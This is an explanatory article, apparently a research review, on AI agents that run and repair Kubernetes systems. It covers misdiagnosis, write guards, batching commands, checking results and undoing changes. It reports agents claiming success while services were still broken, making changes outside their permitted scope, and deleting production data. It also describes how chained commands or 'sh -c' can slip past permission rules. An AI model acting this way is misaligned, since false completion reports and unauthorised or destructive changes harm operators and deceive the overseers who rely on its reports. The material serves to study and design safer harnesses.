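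When the agents misdiagnosed a problem, they blamed the first plausible anomaly they found. In one test, the shop's front end was missing a setting it needed. One agent, Stratus, blamed a low memory limit on a different deployment, while Claude Code blamed the software that traces requests. Neither looked at the front end in any run. An agent that blamed the memory limit would then raise it. This is an unintended change as well as a failed repair, because the edited deployment had nothing to do with the problem.

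Writing the diagnosis down may even make matters worse. Clark and colleagues observed that once an agent has recorded a probable cause, it tends to read later evidence as support for it. In another test, a database had the wrong password, and the program that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, although a basic connection to the database succeeded and only the program's own connection failed, which points to the password. In one run the agent brought up the password command several times and still settled on memory, so a plan written at that point would have addressed the wrong fault.

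Production clusters contain many anomalies that an agent can mistake for the cause of a problem. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself, correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 11 percentage points for every combination of agent and model. Their test systems had at most 40 services, while large companies run thousands.

A better planning instruction might require the agent to list two or three possible causes, and an observation that would distinguish them, before it proposes any change. Experienced engineers work similarly. It is unclear whether this would help an agent, and it is worth testing first because some coding agents did worse with extra steps.

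### When the cluster changes after the plan

A plan that was correct when the agent wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent carries it out, because engineers, other agents and Kubernetes' own controllers may change the cluster in the meantime.

Kubernetes gives each object a version, which changes whenever anything in the object does. Suppose the agent reads the checkout deployment at version 17, with six copies, plans to scale it down to three, and sends the command a minute later. A commit guard is a check that software makes at the moment of the write. An any-change guard blocks the write if anyone has changed anything the system records since the agent read the deployment. A version guard blocks it if checkout is no longer at version 17. A condition guard blocks it unless a stated condition still holds, here that checkout has six copies.

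| What happens in that minute | Version | Copies | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer raises checkout to ten copies for a flash sale | 18 | 10 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An engineer labels checkout with its team's name | 18 | 6 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| An engineer edits the catalogue | 17 | 6 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| A newspaper mentions the shop and traffic triples | 17 | 6 | Allows | Allows | Allows |

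Scaling down would hurt customers after the flash sale starts or the newspaper article appears. It would be harmless after the label or the catalogue edit, so a guard that blocks it in those cases stops useful work.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this trade-off for sixteen infrastructure operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. They used a simulator and a PostgreSQL database, not a cluster. In each trial, just before the write, another program made a harmful change, a harmless change or no change. All three guards stopped every harmful change that their stated conditions covered. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the any-change guard blocked every write, the version guard blocked 80% and the condition guard blocked none. Across all trials, the job was completed safely 29.0% of the time with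 the any-change guard, 38.1% with the version guard and 74.4% with the condition guard.

The 80% reflects the mix of changes the researchers chose, so it isn't a forecast for a real cluster. In a second test, where changes arrived at random times, the proportion of attempts that the version guard needlessly blocked rose from 4.8% to 45.5% as the share of harmless changes increased. Kubernetes may be at the high end of that range, because a deployment's version also changes when the cluster updates its status, for instance as pods become ready.

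The condition guard's perfect score depends on someone having specified the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota, and the condition guard let all five through every time. The other two guards blocked three of them but missed the other two because the change was stored somewhere they didn't check. Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. When the researchers added a check for new references to a file before deleting it, the deletion still went wrong in every trial where another program was adding a reference at that moment. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to wait for the same lock.

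Rereading the state just before acting does not replace a guard, because the state can change between the read and the write. In the database tests, when a change landed in that gap, a separate check was no safer than no check, and both produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials. With randomly timed changes, the separate check did far better, with unsafe writes in no more than 0.2% of trials, but software did the checking and the gap was usually under a millisecond. An agent that runs `kubectl get`, sends the result to the model and then runs `kubectl scale` leaves a gap of seconds. `kubectl scale` already has options that guard against this. `--current-replicas=6` allows the change only if there are still six copies, and `--resource-version` allows it only if the version still matches.

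The guard's effectiveness also depends on where the version number comes from. When the guard used the number in the model's proposal, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. When it used the number the harness had recorded, none got through under the same conditions. Some of the small open models in the study often miscopied the number, one of them in 43.7% of its proposals. If the agent reads version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change then moves the object to 18, the numbers match and the write goes ahead.

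The wording of a refusal strongly affects what an agent does after a block. Zheng and colleagues tested this in cases where no retry was safe. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the state. They retried 26.6% of the time when they were shown the current state instead. When agents were told that a precondition had failed and were shown the current state, they retried 5.2% of the time, and this fell to 1.6% when the message included the condition and the value that broke it.

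## Does running one command at a time make changes safer?

Guards on a write protect against changes someone else made. An agent can also be wrong about what its own last command did, so the usual instruction is to run one command at a time. In the Sock Shop study, Zhang and colleagues told their agents not to combine commands for multiple steps.

Running one command at a time lets the agent see the damage from one change before it makes another, and it makes errors easier to trace. If checkout breaks after a single edit, that edit is the likely cause, but if it breaks after six edits at once, any of them could be responsible. In one Sock Shop round, an agent raised a service's processor limit but lowered its memory limit, and the task failed. A single action is also easier than a long script for a person to review or a permission rule to check.

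### When a script keeps going

Suppose the owner asks the agent to clear out the staging shop, and the agent sends three lines as one script:

```
kubectl config use-context shop-staging
kubectl scale deployment --all --replicas=0
kubectl delete pvc --all
```

The first line switches kubectl to a context, a saved group of settings that selects a cluster and a namespace. The second stops every program in that namespace, and the third deletes the programs' claims to disk space, which often deletes the disks too.

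But the context's real name is `staging`, so the first line fails. By default, a shell continues to the next line after a failure, so the other two lines run in the context that was already active, `shop-prod`. The live shop goes down and starts losing its disks. If the agent had sent the first line by itself, it would have seen the error before changing anything.

Joining the commands with `&&` makes the shell stop at the first one that reports a failure, which would have protected the shop here. It helps less when a command succeeds without achieving its purpose. In `kubectl apply -f checkout-v2.yaml && kubectl delete deployment checkout`, the first command succeeds once Kubernetes has stored the new deployment, even if its pods never start. The second command then deletes the only working checkout. A better script would run `kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout-v2` between the two,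 to wait for the new pods and report a failure if they don't become available in time. But to include such a check, the agent has to know beforehand what to check for.

### One command, several objects

A single command can make many changes. The Kubernetes documentation describes how `kubectl apply` creates and updates objects from a directory of configuration files. The cluster may accept some objects and reject others, so the command can succeed only in part.

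Some teams rely on the command applying as many objects as possible before exiting with an error. Sluiter (2020) reported a bug to Red Hat after its version of the command stopped doing this. His team's deployment process ran the command in a loop until every object was applied, since some objects couldn't be installed until others were ready.

Cawley-Edwards (2023), in *[Question] Bulk Server-side Apply*, asked Kubernetes developers whether the server could accept several objects together, perhaps applying either all of them or none. They replied that Kubernetes doesn't support this. One difficulty is that controllers might act on a state that the server later reverts. Kubernetes' database can handle such transactions, but Kubernetes notifies controllers of changes one object at a time.

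Deletion is a partial exception, because one request can delete a whole collection of objects. An agent that runs one command at a time can still delete everything in a namespace with a single command.

### The arithmetic of six changes

Suppose a job needs six changes, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the agent sends them as a batch and the first error is in command 1, five more commands run after it. If the first error is in command 2, four more run, and so on. Weighting each case by its probability gives the average number of further commands per job:

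0.0500 × 5 + 0.0475 × 4 + 0.0451 × 3 + 0.0429 × 2 + 0.0407 × 1 ≈ 0.70

Only about 26% of jobs contain an error, and in those jobs an average of 2.6 commands follow the first one.

Now suppose the agent runs a check after each change, and each check has an 80% chance of noticing an existing error. The next command runs only if the check misses the error (probability 0.2), the one after that only if two checks miss it (0.04), and so on. The average falls to about 0.05. Most of the benefit depends on the quality of the check:

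| Chance that each check notices the error | Further commands per job after the first error |
|---|---|
| No check | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.05 |

An agent that runs one command at a time but ignores the results is in the top row, along with the batch.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a noticed error stops the run, and that the checks never raise false alarms. If errors are independent, checking only reduces wrong commands from 0.30 per job to 0.27, because a command that follows an error is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The rule matters more when one mistake leads to others, as in the staging script. If the first error makes every later command wrong, a batch runs about 0.97 wrong commands per job, compared with 0.32 with the 80% checks. But an agent that is mistaken about the namespace may well check the wrong namespace too,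 so 80% is probably optimistic for the errors that matter most.

The main limit is that the checks don't prevent the first wrong command, which runs in 26% of jobs with or without them. If that command deletes the orders database, stopping afterwards doesn't help much. In the PocketOS incident, an agent deleted a company's production data with a single call.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents? (2026)* reports that training agents over many turns did not consistently improve their individual actions. The gains were larger after something had gone wrong and late in long tasks. Such an agent should benefit from seeing the result of each command, but this helps little when the first mistake is irreversible.

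### Experiments on batching

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of single commands with batches on a live cluster, so the most direct evidence comes from simulated households and science laboratories. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose one action at a time with agents that chose up to five at once. A third group also chose up to five, but predicted the outcome of each action meant to change something. After each of these actions, the harness compared the prediction with the actual outcome and discarded the rest of the batch if they didn't match.

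| Average score out of 100 | One at a time | Batch | Batch with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in text) | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks with images) | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 |

Batching actions lowered scores by 5 to 10 points. Adding the checks recovered nearly all of that loss, and batching with checks still used about 30% fewer tokens than running one action at a time (tokens are the units of text that models process, weighted here by price). In one failure, an agent tried to put a cup in a closed oven. The move failed, but the batch continued, so the agent switched on the empty oven and waited.

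Zhu and colleagues also tested a batch that stopped only when the simulator reported a failure, much like commands joined with `&&`. With one model on ScienceWorld, this raised the score from 76.0 to about 81.2, roughly halfway to the 86.5 for single actions. The rest of the gap presumably came from actions that ran without an error but didn't do what the agent expected. In the text simulations, about a third of the outcomes the harness checked did not match the agent's prediction.

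One of their variants seems especially suitable for operations work. It let the agent batch actions that only gather information, but ended the batch after any other action. With one model on ALFWorld, it matched the score for single actions and used about 15% fewer tokens. On a cluster, the agent could similarly run several read commands together but only one write at a time. The harness in the main experiment also discarded any change that the agent had planned to make after gathering information in the same batch, since the agent had chosen it without seeing that information.

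Stronger models may lose less from batching actions. On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.5 scored 94.3 with single actions and 92.9 with batches. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop tasks with and without a rule that it must look at the screen after every action. The model scored 91.6% both ways, but took 183 seconds per task with the rule and 127 without it.

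Part of the explanation may be that models can learn which actions to group. *CUA-Gym (2026)* describes an agent that, during training, began grouping predictable steps, such as menu clicks, but not actions whose results it couldn't predict, such as those that depended on a reply from the network. That's encouraging, but *CUA-Gym* attributes the habit to the pressure of a fixed step limit, which applies equally to harmless menu clicks and deletions.

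*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of predefined tools with a plain command line, where an agent can combine several operations in one call. The largest model tested made 24% to 32% fewer calls with the command line and solved slightly more tasks, while the smallest did much worse. The command line also removed some safeguards, including a check that the agent had read a file before editing it, so Fan and colleagues warn against attributing the results to the size of each action.

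All of these experiments measured completed tasks, not damage. In the simulators, an impossible action usually changes nothing, but in the staging script, the commands after the failure were valid and did their work in the wrong place.

### What a reviewer or a permission rule sees

Chained commands can get past a badly designed permission rule. Suppose the shop's harness allows any command that matches `kubectl get *`. If the `*` matches any text, the rule also allows `kubectl get pods && kubectl delete namespace shop-prod`.

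Some coding agents deal with this by splitting the chain. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness separates a command at `&&`, semicolons, line breaks and similar marks. The whole chain runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. A rule that denies a command or requires approval applies if any part matches, even inside a loop. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes a similar check for each part of a chain. These checks remove much, but not all, of the permission-related reason for banning chains. In Claude Code, for instance, a rule against a program doesn't match when the agent runs that program inside `sh -c`.

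Judging each part separately can also miss a dangerous combination. Claude Code asks for approval when a command changes directory and then runs `git`, even if both parts are read-only, because `git` can run programs stored in the new directory. A reviewer at the shop who sees one command at a time could miss a similar danger. `kubectl scale deployment checkout --replicas=0` looks fine to someone who thinks the agent is working in staging, but an earlier command may have switched `kubectl` to the live shop. It would be better to show the reviewer the whole script or require every command to name its context and namespace.

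### Slower repairs and half-changed systems

Running one command at a time takes longer, and customers may be waiting. In the Sock Shop prompt, the suggested pause after each change was two minutes. Six pauses add up to twelve minutes, more than a quarter of the monthly downtime allowed under the web shop's target. Running all six changes as a batch, with one pause at the end, would save ten of those minutes.

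During those minutes the system is half-changed. Suppose the shop is moving to a new payment company, and the agent has updated the checkout but not the program that issues refunds. Customers can pay, but their refunds fail. A batch also passes through a half-changed state, because Kubernetes stores the objects one by one, but that state may last only seconds. When the agent goes step by step, it can last for minutes, or much longer if the agent crashes or reaches its limit on turns. Stopping at an error also leaves the system half-changed. In the arithmetic above, a stopped run counts as a success, but the shop may be worse off with three of the six changes than with all six or none.

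Other agents may also act on the half-finished work. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) studied teams of coding agents that shared files. In one task with a hand-written plan, the team made no errors when it ran the steps in sequence. Running some steps in parallel took about 40% less time, but agents overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another agent had removed. A revised plan that accounted for these dependencies succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running every step in sequence. This suggests that an agent could safely group steps that don't affect one another, if it can identify them correctly.

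### Changes that belong together

Making two changes together is sometimes safer than making them one at a time. Kubernetes rejects a deployment whose CPU request is higher than its CPU limit. In a Sock Shop run, an agent raised the request above the limit, and the change failed. Raising both settings in one edit avoids this. Raising the limit first and then the request would also work, but Kubernetes would normally replace the pods twice.

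Other settings can't safely be changed one at a time, in any order. If checkout moves to a new network port, its health check has to use the new port too. Whichever setting the agent changes first, the new pods will fail their health checks. Both settings belong to the same deployment, so the agent can change them in a single write, which Kubernetes either stores completely or rejects.

This doesn't work when the settings are in different places, such as a password stored in both the database and the checkout service. But the agent can often add an intermediate step that keeps everything working. For example, it can create a second database account with a new password, switch checkout to that account, confirm that payments work, and only then remove the old account. Whether the shop stays open after each step is a better test of the step's size than the number of commands in it.

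## Does checking afterwards catch a bad change?

An agent can only tell whether Sock Shop still works after a change by checking. Some of the agents skipped that step. An agent that does check can still be wrong, because it may read the wrong figure or read the right one before the change has taken effect.

### The reply and the real state

Call the state of the system before an action S and the state afterwards S'. The tool's reply, such as `deployment.apps/checkout scaled`, is separate from both and may describe S' badly. The postcondition can then be written C(S'), which equals 1 if the new state contains everything the action should have achieved, and 0 if anything is missing. When the agent raises checkout from three copies to six, a reasonable postcondition would be:

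C(S') = (the deployment requests six copies) AND (six pods are ready) AND (test payments succeed)

The first part becomes true as soon as Kubernetes stores the new number, so a check that stopped there would pass even if no new pod ever started. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, which uses this notation, describes a similar problem in databases, where a check that a record exists passes even if the record is only half complete. Software can't work out the postcondition from the command alone, so someone who knows what the change is for has to write it.

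The agent may be unable to tell whether C(S') is 1 or 0, so a check needs to be able to return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is the right answer while the new pods are still starting, or when the monitoring system doesn't respond. An agent may repeat a change that worked if it treats "unknown" as false, or leave the shop broken if it treats it as true.

The same paper describes four ways in which a tool's reply can mislead. Suppose checkout has charged sixty customers twice, and the agent runs a script to refund them:

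| Problem | What happens at the shop | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the action ran | The script issues every refund, but the connection drops before the reply arrives | Running it again and refunding everyone twice |
| Delayed visibility | The refunds go through, but the agent reads a copy of the database that is a few seconds behind | Running it again |
| Partial success | The script refunds forty customers and reports success | Telling the owner that the job is done |
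| Conflict with another writer | An engineer has just edited the same orders, so the database rejects the refunds | Forcing the refunds through over the engineer's edit |

Many Kubernetes commands are safe to repeat because they set a value. If the agent sets the checkout service to six copies and then repeats the command, there are still six. Scripts that the agent runs through `kubectl exec` often aren't safe to repeat, and neither is `kubectl rollout restart`, which restarts the pods each time.

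*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) points out that when a refund request times out, the agent sees the same error whether or not the refunds went through, but the safe next step is different in each case. Even a very capable model can't tell by reasoning alone whether they went through. The agent can check the refund records, or retry with the original request's idempotency key if the server supports that.

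If a record has changed since the agent read it, the right response may be to leave the job undone. Wang's benchmark counts a safe stop as correct in this case even though the postcondition is false, so a false postcondition is not always a reason to try again.

### Checking before trying again

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer handles each action like this:

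1. It runs the action with a key that identifies the request.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits and then tests the postcondition.
4. If the answer is true, it reports success. If the answer is unknown, it goes round again and waits longer. If the answer is false, it runs the action again with the same key.
5. After a set number of rounds, it reports failure.

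The test in step 3 only reads, so repeating it does no harm. If the server supports keys, the key protects against a false answer caused by out-of-date data. But the layer accepts a clear success without checking it, so it would miss the script that refunded only forty of sixty customers. As printed, the procedure can also run the action one last time and report failure without checking the result.

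The researchers tried it in 300 simulated runs with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In half of the runs the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other half it had to record an invoice. None of this involved a cluster. The simulator injected all four problems at three levels of severity, with the chance of a timeout rising from 5% to 35%. In each cell below, the first figure is for agents that retried immediately and the second is for agents that used the checking layer:

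| Fault level | Customer jobs completed | Customer runs with duplicate actions | Invoice runs with duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

Agents completed 96% to 100% of the invoice jobs with either method. At the highest fault level, duplicates appeared in three quarters of the runs without checks. Anyone who looked only at the final record would have missed them.

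A company that added such a layer to a sensible agent would probably gain less. The comparison agents had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out the keys, so the results combine the effects of two safeguards and measure them against a weak baseline. Each figure comes from 25 runs, and two of the six reductions in duplicates fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scoring is also a little puzzling, because every customer run with the layer counted as a success, although up to a fifth of them contained duplicate actions. Those duplicates may have been harmless, but the printed postcondition for this job covers only the customer's status and activation date, so it wouldn't detect a second welcome message.

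A separate ablation used the customer job at the medium fault level. Agents that retried without checking completed about 58% of the jobs and produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. Agents that checked but never retried completed about 80%, with duplicates in about 20% of runs, and agents using the full method completed about 72%, with duplicates in about 28%. Checking evidently produced most of the gain, and retrying may have done harm, since each retry gives another chance for a fault. However, the full method had completed 100% of the same jobs at the same fault level in the main test. The paper attributes the difference to a different run configuration, but when results vary by that much, the gap between 80% and 72% doesn't mean much.

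Stronger models may benefit less from checking. Wang tested three models with tools that sometimes reported the wrong outcome, and compared their final claims with and without a way to check whether the action had produced the intended state. Checking reduced wrong claims by 27.8 percentage points on average. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cautious answers already avoided such claims. The tasks were synthetic and triggered each failure deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary work.

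### Twenty incidents under live traffic

Unlike the customer and invoice jobs, which are finished once the records are right, a repair to a production system also has to keep working while people use the system. Fu and colleagues designed Incident-Arena to test this with 20 hand-written tasks on live Kubernetes clusters. Thirteen involve a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, six involve business-management software and one involves an online shop. Typical faults include a pool of database connections that is too small and a maintenance job that overlaps with busy periods. The agent has an hour, can read metrics and logs, and can change only certain parts of the system.

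Fu and colleagues tested ten configurations of model and harness. They ran each configuration three times on every task at each available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials. After the agent stopped, each attempt had to pass two gates. The outcome gate sends fresh traffic for 180 seconds and compares errors, response times and the share of requests served properly with those of a healthy system. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. Fu and colleagues had already confirmed for every task that a reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

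The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials, according to the paper's abstract (the figure is between 60% and 65% elsewhere in the paper). Averaged over all levels of reasoning effort, the ten had pass rates from 26% to 59%.

The service passed the outcome gate in 2,129 trials, but 990 of these then failed the safety gate. All 990 would have passed a check of service health alone.

Many of the 1,948 failures had more than one thing wrong with them:

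| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not last through a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
| The agent changed something off the permitted list | 448 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

(The verdicts of the two gates add up to slightly fewer failures, 1,861.)

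The 448 changes not on the list matter most for accidental harm. Of the 439 with detailed records, 261 were in a different subsystem from the fault, and another 57 changed the right setting but went too far. A check on the original symptom can't reveal a change in another subsystem. The agents didn't see the safety checks, though, so they may have had good reason to think some of these changes were allowed.

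Partial repairs were another common problem. In the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents made only some of the necessary changes in 595 trials, and declared 549 of those trials complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. An alarm can stop when the agent fixes the fault that triggered it, even if a second fault remains.

### When the right fix still fails

In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. Of the trials where it missed at least one of those actions, 5.5% passed.

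That leaves 672 trials in which the agent had applied a correct repair and still failed. In 340 of these, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Sometimes a restart was still in progress or a queue was still draining. More often the fault had left behind something the agent needed to clear, such as a backlog or duplicated records. Most of these services did not recover during the three minutes of testing, so waiting a little longer would not have been enough.

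Another 329 trials failed a safety check, often because of something else the agent did. In 145 trials, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it set the connection pool size correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Fu and colleagues also compared what agents did once the whole fix was in place:

| After the whole fix | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
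| No further changes | 638 | 69.6% |
| Further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |
| Fewer than 5 read-only checks | 518 | 63.4% |
| 5 to 8 read-only checks | 444 | 65.6% |
| 9 or more read-only checks | 607 | 52.3% |

Reading metrics is very unlikely to have broken anything. An agent probably keeps checking and changing things because the service still looks unhealthy, and such a service is more likely to fail the test. This could also explain much of the difference between trials with and without further changes, although further changes can certainly spoil a repair, as the 38 oversized connection pools show. The results therefore don't establish that agents should leave a good repair alone and stop checking it.

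Fu and colleagues argue that task difficulty alone doesn't explain why slower agents fail more often. They compared attempts at the same task for the twelve tasks with enough data. In eleven of them, agents that declared success within two minutes passed more often than agents that took at least five, and the average gap was 20 points. The comparison is useful, but it appears to pool different models, and some models may be both quicker and better at repairs. One attempt at a task may also leave a larger backlog than another.

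To test whether an agent's changes after the fix do harm, researchers could remove its write access in a random half of trials as soon as the whole fix was in place. If those trials passed more often than the others, the later changes were doing harm overall. Some trials would probably do worse without write access, because the agent could no longer clean up the remaining damage.

More reasoning effort improved results only slightly. Eight of the models offered five levels of effort, and their combined pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty range for this 4.6-point gain runs from a 4.8-point loss to a 13.8-point gain. An agent that reasons for longer about the same misleading sign of recovery may just become more confident in it.

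### What a good check reads

In the earlier example, the shop's agent lowered checkout's processor limit to save money, and payments began to time out at the evening peak. If the agent had checked at three in the afternoon, it would have found all the pods ready and processor use below the limit.

Pod readiness was the wrong thing to check, or at least not enough, because customers care whether payments go through. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server had a new identity key that did not match the one in a central registry. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped there, although the stored key was still the old one.

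A test payment at three o'clock would also have succeeded, since the limit only mattered under heavy traffic. To catch the problem, the shop would have to replay a typical evening's traffic against the new setting or keep watching until the peak had passed. This is one reason the Incident-Arena gate measures the service under load and begins at the start of a complete cycle of traffic.

How long an agent should watch after a change depends on the fault. In a variant of one Incident-Arena task, an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could hold. Agents reported the problem as resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write happened to succeed before the fault came back. On the ordinary version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly. Tian and colleagues credit a repair in their benchmark only if the symptom goes away and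 stays away, and only if the agent acted before the benchmark removed the fault by itself. On a real cluster, a passing check doesn't prove that the agent's change fixed the problem. If the problem cleared up for another reason, the agent may leave an unnecessary change behind.

Repairs can also disappear at the next restart. If the agent uses `kubectl exec` to edit a file inside a running container, the edit usually lasts only until Kubernetes replaces the pod. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. Checks on whether the result worked immediately passed 91.5% of the time, compared with 80.9% for checks on whether it would last. Checks on cleanup passed only 38.9% of the time, but they came from just two tasks, so that figure is a poor guide to how well agents clean up in general.

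Restarting a live service is itself a change. At the shop, restarting the cart program as a test would empty every customer's cart. The agent would do better to run the test in staging, or it could compare the running settings with the stored configuration that Kubernetes will use to build the next pod.

Finally, a check has to cover things that should have stayed the same. In Gao and colleagues' registry task, some agents corrected the mismatched key but made another server unreachable. A check on the key alone would have passed. To catch such damage, the harness needs a record from before the change. At the shop, it could save the settings of every deployment and the error rate of every service, then compare them afterwards. If only checkout was due to change, any difference in the cart program's settings should be investigated. The comparison would reveal a command that ran in the wrong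 namespace, but it wouldn't show missing rows in the orders table unless the record covered the database too.

No agent can check everything after every command, so the owner could reasonably keep the longest checks for changes to payments and stored data, and use shorter ones when an agent restarts a catalogue pod.

### Who does the checking

An agent that misunderstood the job will probably check for the wrong result. If it thinks the owner's "normal size" for checkout is three copies when she meant four, it will find three copies and report success.

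Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, measured what a separate checker adds. Their agent had to get eleven open-source applications running on Kubernetes from source code. In one arrangement, a single agent did the work and decided when it had finished. In the other, a second agent, the health judge, wrote test programs based on a person's definition of "healthy", and the first agent had to keep working until the tests passed. The researchers then ran an outside load test to check whether each deployment really worked.

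| | Declared success | Passed the outside test | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 11 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 46 minutes | 6.2 million |
| With a health judge | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 107 minutes | 21.9 million |

The single agents had left out databases that the applications needed, or stopped before all the services were running. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to agents getting deep in the details of a build, losing sight of the overall goal and mistaking progress on one part for completion of the whole. The judge began each round with a fresh context, which didn't include the history of the build.

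The difference is impressive for eleven applications, but the judge's independence may not account for all of it. The judge also made the first agent work more than twice as long. The judge's tests concentrated on the traffic users would send, which is close to what the outside test measured, so a single agent with the same tests might have done better than four out of eleven. A separate judge can also fail. When Li and colleagues used their system to repair 200 incidents, it was supposed to continue until every health check passed, but it fully repaired only 80.9% of them.

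A second model that only reads the first one's account is a much weaker safeguard. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 conversations between simulated customers and service agents. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 48% of the failed retail ones. Advani asked five models to judge from the transcripts whether the task had succeeded. A judge that guessed would tell a false success from a real one half of the time. No judge reached 65%, even with the full task description. The judges tended to believe confident closing statements, which also appear in false successes.

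In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could inspect the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed conversations. Advani treats this as a correlation, since only one set of tasks worked this way and it differed from the others in more than one respect. It is plausible, though, that a false claim is harder to maintain when someone else can check the result.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that reviewers who work from the same requirements and assumptions are likely to overlook the same things. If the shop's written requirements don't mention that the cart program keeps its carts in memory, five reviewing agents may all approve a restart. Krentsel and colleagues recommend taking measurements from an independent source and deciding in advance how to respond to each alarm. The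 paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but Advani's results fit it.

In a sensible arrangement, the shop's owner would define what counts as a working checkout before the agent starts, perhaps with a script that places a test order and reads the payment back from the database. The harness would run the script after every change to checkout, and the agent would have no permission to edit the script. The agent could still run its own checks to help decide what to do next, but a passing report from the agent wouldn't be enough to close the incident.

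### Damage that a check finds too late

Even a perfect check runs after the change, so it can't prevent an outage. It can shorten one, particularly if a failed check triggers an automatic reversal. But if the change stops checkout completely and the harness monitors for three minutes before reacting, the shop has already used about 7% of its monthly downtime allowance.

Checking afterwards helps even less when the damage is permanent. Suppose the agent empties the orders table and then tests whether the table still has the right number of rows. The test correctly returns false, but the orders are still gone. The verify-before-retry procedure doesn't help either, because it doesn't test the postcondition until the action has run.

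Some commands destroy data without looking like changes. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks asks the agent to recover a damaged SQLite database. SQLite can keep recent changes in a separate file, the write-ahead log, before merging them into the main database. Opening the database can start that merge and discard the evidence needed for the recovery. Of the 18 combinations of agent and model, 13 made this mistake at least once. The agents were trying to diagnose the problem, as a careful agent should before making a change. A check afterwards could only have shown that the evidence was missing, so they needed to copy the log before opening the database.

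## Can a bad change be undone?

Copying the database's log first would have worked because the copy would have preserved the earlier state. Engineers call returning a system to a recorded earlier state a rollback. If the shop can roll back an agent's mistake, the harm is limited to what happened between the mistake and the rollback.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration, and a record is only the first. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. An agent that raises checkout from three copies to six and records the original number normally meets all three.

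The paper sorts actions into five classes, which look roughly like this at the shop:

| Class | Example | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Listing the pods | None needed |
| Restorable | Changing the number of checkout copies or a configuration value | Write the old value back |
| Compensable | Emailing customers the wrong delivery date | Send a correction |
| Hard to recover | Deleting the only copy of a key issued by the payment company | Ask the company for a new key |
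| Irreversible | Deleting the orders along with their only backup | None |

The email is a borderline case. Waghmare and Sufi would class it as irreversible, because customers can't unread a message. A correction is usually enough for a wrong delivery date, but not for a leaked list of home addresses. The last row is clearer and resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the deletion also removed backups.

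Classifying actions in advance is harder than it looks from the table. Sufi re-rated a sample of tools the project had already labelled, with an AI system proposing most of the new ratings. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the existing labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

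### Restoring the old state can erase new work

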